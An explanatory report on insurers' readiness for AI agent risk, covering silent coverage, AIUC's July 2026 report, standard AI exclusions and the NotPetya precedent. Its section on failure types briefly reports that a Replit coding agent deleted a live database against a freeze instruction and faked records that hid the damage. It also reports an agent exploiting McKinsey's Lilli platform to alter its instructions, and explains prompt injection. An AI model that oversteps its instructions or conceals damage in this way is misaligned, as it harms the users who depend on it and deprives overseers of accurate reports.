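# Insurers' readiness for the risks of AI agents

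## The July 2026 report and the insurance terms it uses

Businesses have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take instructions in plain language, plan, and then act with little or no human oversight, for instance by paying a supplier or deleting a file. When an agent makes a costly mistake, an insurer may have to pay for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, "over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk sits in silent coverage". Silent coverage is cover that exists because a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, so the insurer may owe money for losses it never priced. Trout and colleagues credit the figure to another source. It is a share, so it does not show how large the total exposure is.

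The 90% figure is also specifically about agents, though some press accounts applied it more broadly. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, which summarised a *Financial Times* story of 14 July, applied it to insurers' exposure to artificial intelligence in general. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) kept the narrower wording. The distinction matters because a very large AI claim can have nothing to do with agents. S&P Global reported that the AI company Anthropic signed a $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 with authors who had accused it of pirating half a million books. Their complaint was about how the company obtained the books and did not depend on anything an agent did.

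The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, published the July report. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). AIUC maintains a certification standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits agents by trying to make them fail, and sells liability insurance priced on how safe the agent proves to be. It therefore stands to earn from the kind of cover the report recommends.

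Four of the 37 authors work for AIUC, including Cristian Trout, the lead author, and Rune Kvist, the chief executive. The other 33 include staff of the insurers Generali and QBE and the brokers Aon and Tysers, academics from Stanford, Edinburgh and elsewhere, and researchers at policy institutes such as RAND and GovAI. The list also includes one researcher from Anthropic, Matthew Botvinick, and one from OpenAI, Adrien Ecoffet. According to a note on the title page, Trout is the only author whose listing implies agreement with all the claims, and no author's listing implies an employer's endorsement.

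### What an AI agent can do, and how it fails

A chatbot only returns text. If someone asks how to cancel an order, it gives instructions that a person can check before following. An agent with access to the account can cancel the order and claim the refund itself, without a person checking each step, so the money may have moved before anyone notices an error.

Li's article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes how much access people are willing to give AI agents. OpenClaw, a free agent that became popular in January 2026 under the name Clawdbot, takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read its user's email, manage a calendar, deploy code and run commands on the machine. It also permanently deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Li explains that no legal system treats an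 agent as a person. The law regards it as a tool and attributes its actions to its owner, so the owner needs the insurance.

More than one business in the supply chain may need this insurance. At the top are the foundation model providers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose general-purpose models other firms build on. Developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes a tool for lawyers, turn those models into agents. Other firms then use the agents in their work, and Trout and colleagues give JP Morgan Chase and the health company Kaiser Permanente as examples. Most of their argument concerns the developers and the firms that use agents, because there are enough of them for an insurer to spread its risk.

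Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into four kinds. In a reliability failure, the system does a task well many times and then gets a similar one badly wrong. Their example is Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. The chatbot only answered questions, so it is a less clear example of an agent than of a reliability failure. In an alignment failure, the system pursues something other than what its developer or customer wanted. A coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and it faked about 4,000 records, which hid the damage.

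Security failures arise because an agent's access to tools and data gives attackers a new way in. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read and follow, which is called prompt injection. Trout and colleagues cite a case in which an autonomous agent attacked Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, by exploiting a flaw in it. Within two hours, the agent could read and alter the platform's database, including the standing instructions that govern how Lilli behaves.

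The remaining kind, multi-agent failure, comes from agents interacting with one another. In one study, two agents received the same scam and each correctly classified it as fake. But they agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

Trout and colleagues don't include a fifth kind for tasks that agents cannot do, reasoning that businesses don't deploy agents that are incapable of the job. Insurers worry about agents that work most of the time but sometimes fail.

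### How an insurer makes money

An insurer charges many customers a premium, which is the price of a policy, and pays for the losses of the few who have them. Suppose an insurer sells the same policy to 1,000 technology firms at $12,000 a year each, collecting $12 million. Based on past claims, it expects ten of those firms to lose $700,000 each, or $7 million in total. The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, here 58%. Salaries, brokers' commissions and other expenses take another $3.5 million. The combined ratio, which counts both claims and expenses, is therefore 87.5% of premiums, and the remaining $1.5 million is profit. An insurer can survive a combined ratio somewhat above 100% because it also earns a return by investing the premiums.

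All of this depends on the estimate of ten claims. If the 1,000 firms take up AI agents, and the agents cause five more losses of the same size, claims rise to $10.5 million and the combined ratio to 117%. The insurer then loses $2 million on business that looked sound when it set the price. Insurers hold reserves for claims they expect to pay, and capital for losses beyond that. Regulators typically base the minimum capital on a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. But a risk that an insurer has not noticed will be missing from its reserve and capital calculations as well as from its prices.

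Insurers also restrict what they can lose on any one customer. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually for all claims in a year, and the policyholder bears any losses beyond it. A sub-limit caps one kind of loss within that total. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. Insurers often add exclusions by endorsement, a document attached to the policy that widens, narrows or clarifies its cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, produced an exclusion endorsement for AI in January 2026. Rosanes reports that insurers can add it to a standard general liability policy to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

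An insurer can also buy insurance for itself from a reinsurer, which takes on part of the insurer's losses in return for a premium. The insurer in the example might keep the first $9 million of a year's claims and have a reinsurer pay the next $5 million. If claims came to $10.5 million, the reinsurer would owe $1.5 million. Reinsurance lets an insurer sell larger policies than its own capital would support. It can also pass a pricing mistake on to the reinsurer, which may well have relied on the same estimate of ten claims.

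### The four policies most exposed

Trout and colleagues find that exposure to AI agents is concentrated in four kinds of business policy. A policy can cover first-party losses, which are damage to the policyholder's own business, or liability, which is what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed.

Cyber insurance covers some of both. It pays for data breaches, ransomware attacks and network outages, for the cost of responding and repairing, and for some regulatory fines. It would cover Li's hypothetical case in which an agent leaks its own login details while connecting to another company's service, exposing internal documents.

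A technology errors and omissions policy covers a technology firm's liability when its product or service fails and costs a customer money. It is one of a wider group of policies for professional mistakes, called professional indemnity in Britain and Europe. If a firm sells a bookkeeping agent that files a client's accounts wrongly, this is the first policy the firm would claim on.

Almost every business carries a commercial general liability policy. It covers injury to other people, damage to their property, and advertising injury, which includes defamation and similar wrongs. Agents that work only with software rarely damage anything physical, but Trout and colleagues expect that to change quickly as agents move into buildings, vehicles and factories.

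Directors and officers insurance protects the people who run a company, and often the company itself, against claims that they managed it badly or misled investors. Even if an agent harms no customers, shareholders might sue because the board exaggerated what its agents could do or let them operate without supervision.

### Silent and affirmative coverage

Any of these policies can cover a loss that AI causes without mentioning AI, which is called silent coverage. Suppose a software company sells a restaurant chain an agent that orders ingredients. The agent turns a request for 40 cases of fish into an order for 40 pallets and pays the supplier, and $400,000 worth of fish spoils. The chain sues. The software company has a technology errors and omissions policy with a $2 million limit that covers losses its customers suffer because of errors in its products. The policy doesn't mention AI,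 but the insurer probably owes the $400,000, even though it set the premium based on the record of ordinary software bugs.

With affirmative coverage, the insurer names AI losses in the policy, specifies when it will pay for them, and sets a price that reflects them. In the fish case, the insurer might have added an endorsement covering mistakes by AI agents up to a sub-limit of $250,000, for an extra $1,500 a year. The insurer would then pay $250,000 and the software company would pay the remaining $150,000. If the endorsement had excluded AI losses instead, the software company would pay the full $400,000.

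On these invented numbers, the software company does best under the silent policy if its insurer pays without a dispute, which it may not. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) defines the problem much as Trout and colleagues do, as risk that policy wordings neither explicitly cover nor exclude, and warns policyholders that they may discover a gap only when they claim. The 90% is therefore the share of AI agent losses for which the policy wording doesn't settle who pays. It is not a forecast of the share that insurers will pay or that businesses will bear alone.

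Others have described the same silence without putting that number on it. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research institute, studied the policy forms that insurers file with US regulators and concluded in September 2026 that most of the market had not declared a position on AI losses. The filings showed directly which insurers exclude AI, but Romanosky and Robinson inferred the silent group by elimination (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Their work is also not wholly separate from AIUC's, since Romanosky is one of the AIUC report's 37 authors. In November, the insurer Allianz Commercial, which employs none of those authors, similarly warned that AI losses are hidden inside cyber, directors and officers, and liability policies, so confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing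 policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

Insurers also use AI agents in their own work. Insurance Times' *The widespread deployment of AI agents marks a pivotal shift for insurers* (2026) discusses the risks of that use, which are a separate question from what insurers owe when a customer's agent goes wrong.

There are three positions on that question. Trout and colleagues want insurers to write affirmative coverage, and argue that the industry could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if it coordinates. Some insurers would rather exclude AI losses from the policies they already sell. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes this movement. It includes American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American, which have asked regulators for permission to limit what they owe on AI claims, according to S&P Global. PYMNTS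 reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance.

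## The case that insurers are unprepared and should write explicit cover

Trout and colleagues argue for affirmative coverage from four premises:

1. Insurers already carry the risk of AI agents, mostly as silent coverage, and the exposure is growing.
2. Agents change faster than claims records build up, so insurers can't wait for past losses to reveal the right price.
3. Excluding AI losses protects insurers but leaves businesses to bear those losses themselves.
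4. No single insurer has enough reason to pay for the data, standards and research that would make agents insurable, because its competitors would benefit too.

They conclude that insurers should build these things together and use them to sell affirmative coverage.

The exposure grows as businesses use more agents. Business spending on the most advanced AI models more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. They cite forecasts for the 2030 agent market that range from about $100 billion to several trillion dollars.

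An insurer facing a new risk usually offers a little cover, watches the claims, and offers more as its estimates improve. Trout and colleagues think agents develop too quickly for this. They cite measurements in which the length of task an agent can finish without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean larger losses, but last year's claims would come from weaker agents doing shorter tasks.

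Trout and colleagues accept that excluding AI losses from existing policies is prudent, because insurers priced those policies for different risks. Agents take open-ended instructions, unlike conventional software, which usually does the same thing every time and has a limited purpose. Employees can also be tricked, for example by a scam email, but they don't all change at once, as agents can when a developer updates their model. But Trout and colleagues argue that an exclusion only changes who pays for a loss. They point out that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear power until insurance limited their possible losses, and that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance. They expect businesses to be similarly reluctant to rely on agents they can't insure.

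Businesses could instead pay a specialist to check their agents. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK alone sell such checks. Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer has a stronger reason to check properly, because it pays for the mistakes of an agent it covers, while a specialist loses little if it approves an unsafe one.

### The eight components of the "AI insurance stack"

Trout and colleagues call the things insurers need to build an "AI insurance stack". It has eight components:

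- incident data, which insurers would pool so that they can all learn from failures and near misses;
- accumulation research and catastrophe modelling, to estimate how one cause could produce losses on many policies at once;
- standards, which would set the minimum safeguards an agent needs before an insurer will cover it;
- contract design, meaning clear and consistent wording on which AI losses a policy covers;
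- risk selection and evaluation, in which insurers would test agents as well as sending their owners a questionnaire;
- pricing, which would use those test results to supplement a short claims history;
- monitoring and loss control, to keep up with changes to an agent during the policy;
- incident response and claims management, to contain the damage, pay valid claims and find out what went wrong.

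Many of these components work poorly alone. Suppose an insurer covers a company's customer service agent but excludes losses caused by a fault in the agent's foundation model, and the agent gives thousands of customers the wrong refund. To apply the exclusion, the insurer has to show that the fault lay in the model and not in the software the company built around it. It can do that only if the company kept detailed logs, which a standard could have required. Trout and colleagues call this a cold-start problem, because an insurer that builds one component may see little benefit until others exist.

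### Whether underwriters misjudge their customers

Trout and colleagues compare two surveys to show that insurers are unready. In one, nearly half of the underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues infer that underwriters are too confident.

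The underwriters' answers come from a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance marketplace. The association listed 65 ways AI could cause an insured loss, such as giving a client bad advice or injuring a passenger in a self-driving car. In April 2025 it asked members 31 questions about any scenario within their expertise, and it collected 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. In 45% of responses, members said policyholders' safety procedures were adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. Another 37% said the procedures were adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% said they were inadequate. Trout and colleagues use only the 45%, but adding the 37% brings the total to 82%, so the respondents were more confident than "nearly half" suggests.

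However, their confidence was about AI in general, not agents specifically, and few people responded on any one scenario. The Lloyd's Market Association received at most 19 responses for a scenario and analysed only the four scenarios with the most responses. One of these, in which an AI malfunction takes a company's computer systems offline, is fairly close to a mistake an agent might make. The percentages for it are multiples of 12.5, which implies 8 or 16 responses, so the 12.5% who called policyholders' procedures inadequate were one or two people.

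Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of the companies surveyed had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, but it doesn't print the wording of the question. The survey covered 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all at organisations that already used AI every day. Only 23% of the companies were using agents even moderately. A company that hardly uses agents has little reason to develop a mature system for governing them, so the other 79% are not all running agents without proper control.

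The gap between 45% and 21% doesn't measure overconfidence, because the 45% is a share of responses about other companies' use of AI in general, while the 21% is a share of companies describing their own governance of agents. "Adequate" is also a lower bar than "mature". If 20% of an insurer's customers had mature governance and another 60% had basic controls that worked, an underwriter could reasonably call their risk management adequate in most cases. That would be consistent with both surveys' results. Underwriters may also have better customers than average because they turn bad risks away. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that it explains the whole gap.

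Many respondents to the Lloyd's survey said the questions were hard to answer, which is stronger evidence of unreadiness than the 45%. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, this is because insurers collect little information about AI during underwriting, so they often don't know whether a customer uses it, and because they have few records of claims to which AI contributed. Even an insurer with good judgement can't charge for the risk of an agent it doesn't know its customer has.

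Deloitte's later survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), is a better source on businesses because it covers only organisations that are at least piloting agents. Its 501 respondents, all US leaders, answered between April and June 2026. Only 39% considered their organisation prepared on risk, security and governance, and 70% did not feel they could trust and govern agents. These are self-assessments too, but they suggest that most businesses adopting agents see weaknesses in their own controls. To find out whether underwriters overrate those controls, researchers would have to ask them about the same businesses.

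### Whether businesses would buy the cover

Survey evidence also suggests that affirmative cover would find customers. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people who make or influence their organisation's insurance decisions, with 100 each in the US, China, Japan, the UK, Germany and France. All their organisations used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years. More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey was carried out in February 2025 for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers.

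Survey respondents were not committing any money and had no actual policy to consider. They said how much extra they would pay for "Gen-AI-related coverage", as a share of their organisation's current insurance costs. A firm spending $200,000 a year on insurance could agree to pay another $20,000 without knowing whether that would buy $1 million of cover or $50 million. Jia and colleagues themselves call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution in interpreting it. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay at least 10% more, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large firms.

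More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms also believed that their insurance already covered generative AI risks. Some of them may be right, given how much silent coverage exists. A firm that believes it has cover has little reason to pay for it again, though it might buy explicit cover if its insurer added an exclusion.

Demand was strongest among the firms that used generative AI most often or had experienced severe failures with it. Jia and colleagues see this as a possible sign of adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy most when an insurer cannot tell good risks from bad. Suppose half the firms in a market can expect AI losses of $2,000 a year and the other half $10,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $7,000. The safer firms decline because the price is far above their expected losses, and the insurer loses an average of $3,000 a year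 on each remaining customer. This risk of losing money despite strong demand is why Trout and colleagues strongly emphasize testing agents before insuring them.

As further evidence of demand, Trout and colleagues say that some 60% of business leaders have deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worry about errors and malfunctions. They write that it is "no coincidence" that over 90% of businesses want AI insurance. The 60% figure comes from a Boston Consulting Group survey of 2,360 executives. *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026) makes clear that it applies only to the 640 chief executives in the survey, and does not connect the slowdown to insurance. Nearly all the chief executives expected agents to help produce a measurable return in 2026, and only 6% of companies planned to scale back their investment if AI failed to deliver that year.

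A chief executive might slow a project to test an agent for longer, and an insurer might demand the same tests. The survey shows that companies worry about the failures insurance would cover, but not how many would move faster with a policy.

### The $200 billion estimate

AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of US gross domestic product (GDP) depends on whether insurers take on AI risk and help businesses manage it.

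The calculation starts with US GDP of $30 trillion and growth of 2% a year without AI, which gives $36.57 trillion after ten years. AIUC then adds a gain from AI. In *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled AI's effect on different countries. Trout and colleagues cite IMF work for a US gain of up to 5.4% over ten years, which is up to $1.97 trillion on that baseline.

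In the IMF model, a country's gain from AI depends partly on how prepared it is, which the IMF scores from 0 to 1. The US scores 0.77. AIUC assumes the score would be 0.71 if insurers did badly and 0.79 if they did well, and scales the gain in proportion. The lower score would reduce the US gain from 5.4% to 4.98% (5.4% × 0.71 / 0.77).

| Case | Preparedness score | Gain from AI | Gain in year ten | Difference from baseline |
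|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers do badly | 0.71 | 4.98% | $1.82 trillion | −$154 billion |
| Baseline | 0.77 | 5.40% | $1.97 trillion | none |
| Insurers do well | 0.79 | 5.54% | $2.03 trillion | +$51 billion |

The $205 billion estimate is the difference between the worst case and the best. Compared with the baseline, the cost of insurers doing badly is $154 billion.

The scores of 0.71 and 0.79 are AIUC's assumptions, and the $205 billion estimate depends heavily on them. Regulation and ethics make up a quarter of the preparedness score, and AIUC assumes that insurers would affect only that part, by acting as a kind of private regulator. To lower the whole score by 0.06, insurers' failure would have to lower that part by 24% of its full range, and AIUC cites no measurement of an effect that large. Each 0.01 on the overall score is worth about $26 billion, so if insurers could move it by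 only 0.01 in either direction, the estimate would fall to $51 billion.

AIUC also assumed that small changes in the preparedness score would change the gain roughly in proportion, because it did not have the full IMF model. The 5.4% gain is itself uncertain. The working paper by Cerutti and colleagues carries a notice that such papers describe research in progress and do not necessarily represent the IMF's views. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they write that economists still disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. If the gain were half as large, AIUC's estimate would halve to about $103 billion.

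The $205 billion is the difference in a single year's GDP, ten years from now. Trout and colleagues describe it as money left on the table "over a decade", which readers could mistake for the ten-year total. If the gap were $20.5 billion in the first year and grew by that amount each year, the total would be about $1.1 trillion. The gap in the tenth year would be about 0.5% of the US economy.

### Cover in the billions by 2030

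The billions of dollars in cover that Trout and colleagues think achievable by 2030 would come from several insurers. Large businesses buy cover in a tower, a stack of policies from different insurers, each of which starts to pay when losses pass the limit of the policy below. If the first insurer's limit is $100 million and the second covers the next $200 million, then on a loss of $250 million the first insurer pays $100 million and the second pays $150 million.

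Reaching limits that high by 2030 depends on whether insurers coordinate to build the shared parts of the stack, and whether they can reliably profit at premiums customers will pay. Jia and colleagues are more cautious about the near term. They think insurers may be reluctant to offer high limits, as they were in the early days of cyber insurance, because potential losses are large and insurers struggle to verify how well businesses manage the risk.

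Even if limits reach the billions, the cover would have gaps. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that they can't currently insure, such as failures at foundation model providers. A business with a billion dollars of cover could therefore receive nothing if the fault lay in the model its agent runs on. Trout and colleagues also expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes costing more than $50 billion.

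Trout and colleagues expect most insurers to keep their claims data private unless the industry deliberately coordinates to share it, because an insurer that enters a new market early can profit from data its rivals lack.

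## The case for excluding AI losses from existing policies

Insurers that exclude AI losses argue mainly that a policy shouldn't pay for a risk its premium never reflected. Joe Lam helped write the most widely available AI exclusions as a vice president of Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office. He told Jergler that insurance is an exchange, so an insurer must be willing to accept a customer's exposure for the premium it collects. Without exclusions, Lam said, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A bakery could then lose its cover for customers who slip on a wet floor because its insurer was worried about its AI ordering agent. American International Group gave Illinois regulators a related reason, that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and claims involving it will probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks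 from corporate policies*.

The price argument is strongest where an agent causes larger losses than whatever it replaced. Suppose an accounting firm pays $10,000 a year for professional indemnity cover, priced on the mistakes its clerks make, and then gives half their work to an agent. If the agent's mistakes cost as much as the clerks' did on the same work, the insurer's expected claims don't change, and an AI exclusion would leave the firm paying the same premium for cover on only half the work. If the agent's mistakes cost twice as much, expected claims rise by 50% and the premium is too low.

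A clear exclusion can also spare the insurer and the policyholder a lawsuit. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover AI explicitly, warn that silent coverage of an unforeseen risk, where the policy neither includes nor excludes it, is likely to lead to a legal battle. A business that knows about an exclusion when it buys the policy can look for other cover or restrict what its agent may do.

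Exclusions can protect an insurer's other customers too. Take the earlier example of an insurer with 1,000 technology firms, $12 million in premiums, $3.5 million in expenses and ten expected claims of $700,000 each. Suppose it also has $6 million of capital and no reinsurance. If agents cause 20 more losses of the same size, the insurer owes $21 million but has only $14.5 million to pay it. If it split that equally, each claimant would get about $483,000, including the ten whose losses had nothing to do with AI.

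Either an exclusion or a sub-limit would have protected those ten. If the insurer had capped each AI loss at $100,000, the 20 extra claims would have cost $2 million instead of $14 million. It would have lost $500,000 that year and stayed solvent. Some insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The danger of insolvency is therefore a reason to limit AI losses, but not necessarily to exclude them.

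### The standard exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office introduced three AI exclusions for US liability policies in January 2026. Two of these, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, modify the commercial general liability policy. The third, CG 35 08, modifies a separate policy for products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

| Form | Policy it modifies | Losses it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
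|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

If an insurer adds CG 40 48 to a policy, the business loses cover for an AI-written advertisement that defames a competitor, but keeps it for an AI-written manual that leads to an injury. CG 40 47 removes cover for both.

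Verisk's three generative AI exclusions are optional for insurers, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big “I”, a US association of independent insurance agents. Verisk wrote them after insurers asked for a way to deal with the risk. They could still spread widely, because Verisk's forms underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, a figure PYMNTS takes from a law firm.

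The forms share one definition of generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for advertising injury, CG 40 48, defines it as a machine-learning system or model that has learned from data and can produce content or responses. The definition gives code, video, audio, images and text as examples, but other kinds of output count too. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for products, CG 35 08, has identical wording, and the law firm Cohen Seglias quotes the same words from CG 40 47 in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. Verisk drew on definitions from government bodies and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state insurance regulators.

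This definition classifies a system by what it can produce, regardless of whether it can also act. Suppose a furniture maker uses a chatbot to draft assembly instructions, and an employee prints them without noticing a missing step. A shelf falls and injures a customer. In another case, a landlord's AI agent turns off a building's heating on a freezing night to save money, and a pipe bursts and ruins a tenant's stock. If both systems run on language models, both are generative AI, and CG 40 47 would remove cover for both losses. But the furniture maker had a chance to catch the chatbot's mistake, while the landlord's agent acted without anyone checking.

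Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for excluding AI risk, but object that it groups agents that plan and act with systems that return content and wait for further input. An insurer that is comfortable with chatbots but worried about agents can't use the standard wording to exclude only agents. Some insurers have written definitions that name autonomous agents, along with large language models and image generators, according to Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' regulatory filings. Its findings appear in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

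The phrase "arising out of" may cause as much trouble as the definition. One Insuraviews presenter warned that the new wording could amount to "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". If a builder's scheduling agent sends a crane to a site a day early and the driver injures a passer-by, a court might have to decide whether the injury arose out of the agent or only out of bad driving. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects the new exclusions to lead to disputes over coverage.

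None of the three standard forms changes a technology errors and omissions policy, so they do not affect coverage for purely financial losses, such as those from the bookkeeping agent's mistakes described earlier.

### Exclusions that insurers wrote themselves

In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion, which applies to financial losses. It is for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which protect people who manage employee benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders, the exclusion applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. It also applies to claims based on a company's statements about AI, on alleged breaches of AI law, and on demands that the company investigate or monitor AI risks.

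Berkley's definition of AI is wider than the standard one because it doesn't require a system to create content. It covers machine-based systems that make inferences to meet explicit or implicit objectives, which could include a spam filter or a credit-scoring model. According to Jergler, the exclusion even applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A company that sells AI agents would have very little coverage under an errors and omissions policy with this exclusion, because nearly every claim against it would involve AI.

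Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own AI exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues. But Insuraviews found that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026, with Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounting for almost 28%. Most of the definitions in those filings resembled the Insurance Services Office's wording.

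About 40% of these exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which add cover above the limits of a business's main policy. A business can therefore lose most of its AI cover while its main policy stays the same. Suppose it has a $1 million general liability policy that doesn't mention AI and a $10 million umbrella policy that excludes it. If an agent causes an injury that costs $4 million, the first policy may pay $1 million, and the business has to pay the other $3 million itself.

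### What regulators have approved

US insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators, who have so far approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms, according to Trout and colleagues. The figure comes from the news site The Information. PYMNTS, citing the same reporting, applies it more narrowly to requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

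Insuraviews found a much lower approval rate, just over 41%, but it also found that regulators had rejected less than 1% of filings. The remaining 58% or so had neither outcome. Some of those may have been awaiting a decision in April, and some states let an insurer use a form unless the regulator objects by a deadline. Regulators approved about 98% of the filings with a recorded decision, so both sources indicate that refusals are rare. The reasons for refusal included overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

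Insurers often file wording to keep it in reserve, and an underwriter may apply an approved form only to the customers who look riskiest. The approval rate therefore shows how free insurers are to exclude AI losses, but it is a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover.

### How far exclusions have spread

*AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns* (Recamara) reports that the broker Willis found a "structural break" in professional liability insurance between January 2025 and January 2026. Over that year, the market moved from policies that didn't mention AI to policies with either explicit AI terms or absolute exclusions. Businesses without documented AI governance now face refusals when they try to renew.

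"Structural break" suggests a more complete change than the rest of the evidence supports. Willis itself found that some insurers still rely on silent wording. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Risks Are Emerging Across Existing Insurance Policies, Willis Says*, also reports from its review that AI losses, including professional ones, frequently surface under policies that don't mention AI. Both fit RAND's finding that most of the market hasn't declared a position. Professional liability may have moved faster than other kinds of insurance, but many policies remain silent.

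There is less evidence of how widely insurers use the exclusions. In July, Lam didn't know how many insurers had adopted the standard ones. Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by September at least one of these exclusions was on thousands of general liability policies. The United States has about six million businesses with employees, so thousands of policies could still be a small share of the market. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover.

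Some of the boldest claims about how widely insurers are excluding AI come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Before the standard forms took effect, the co-founder of Testudo, a startup that insures generative AI risks, predicted that 95% of insurers would immediately use them. RAND's findings suggest that figure was far too high. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with the evidence to price AI, believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). The law firm Fenwick likewise describes exclusions as more common than explicit grants of cover.

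Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects some version of them to reach most kinds of policy quickly. But she told Jergler that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some competitors may charge extra for AI risks instead.

### The precedent of silent cyber cover

Insurers have faced a similar problem with cyber attacks. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Many of the victims filed claims on their ordinary property insurance.

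The American drug company Merck put its losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyber attack at $1.4 billion. It claimed on "all risks" property policies, which covered up to $1.75 billion in losses from any risk they didn't specifically exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion was about traditional warfare and that the insurers hadn't changed its wording even though they knew cyber attacks by states were becoming more common. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and the insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. In 2022 the food company Mondelez and its insurer, Zurich, settled a similar dispute over a $100 million claim.

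Supporters of exclusions say insurers should change their wording before a large loss because courts may not side with them afterwards, and Merck's case supports that view. But Merck's insurers already had an exclusion, and they still ended up in court and lost because its wording didn't clearly fit the attack. AI exclusions do name the technology, but as of July 2026 no court had decided a leading case on how to read them. McMullin expects the first disputes to involve errors and omissions policies and directors and officers policies.

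Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, consulted on the problem of silent cyber cover in November 2016, before the NotPetya attack. It published its expectations in July 2017, days after the attack. In January 2019 it told insurers to draw up plans to reduce their unintended exposure. Lloyd's of London went further that July, requiring policies to make clear whether they covered cyber losses. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and reached other kinds of insurance in stages by July 2021.

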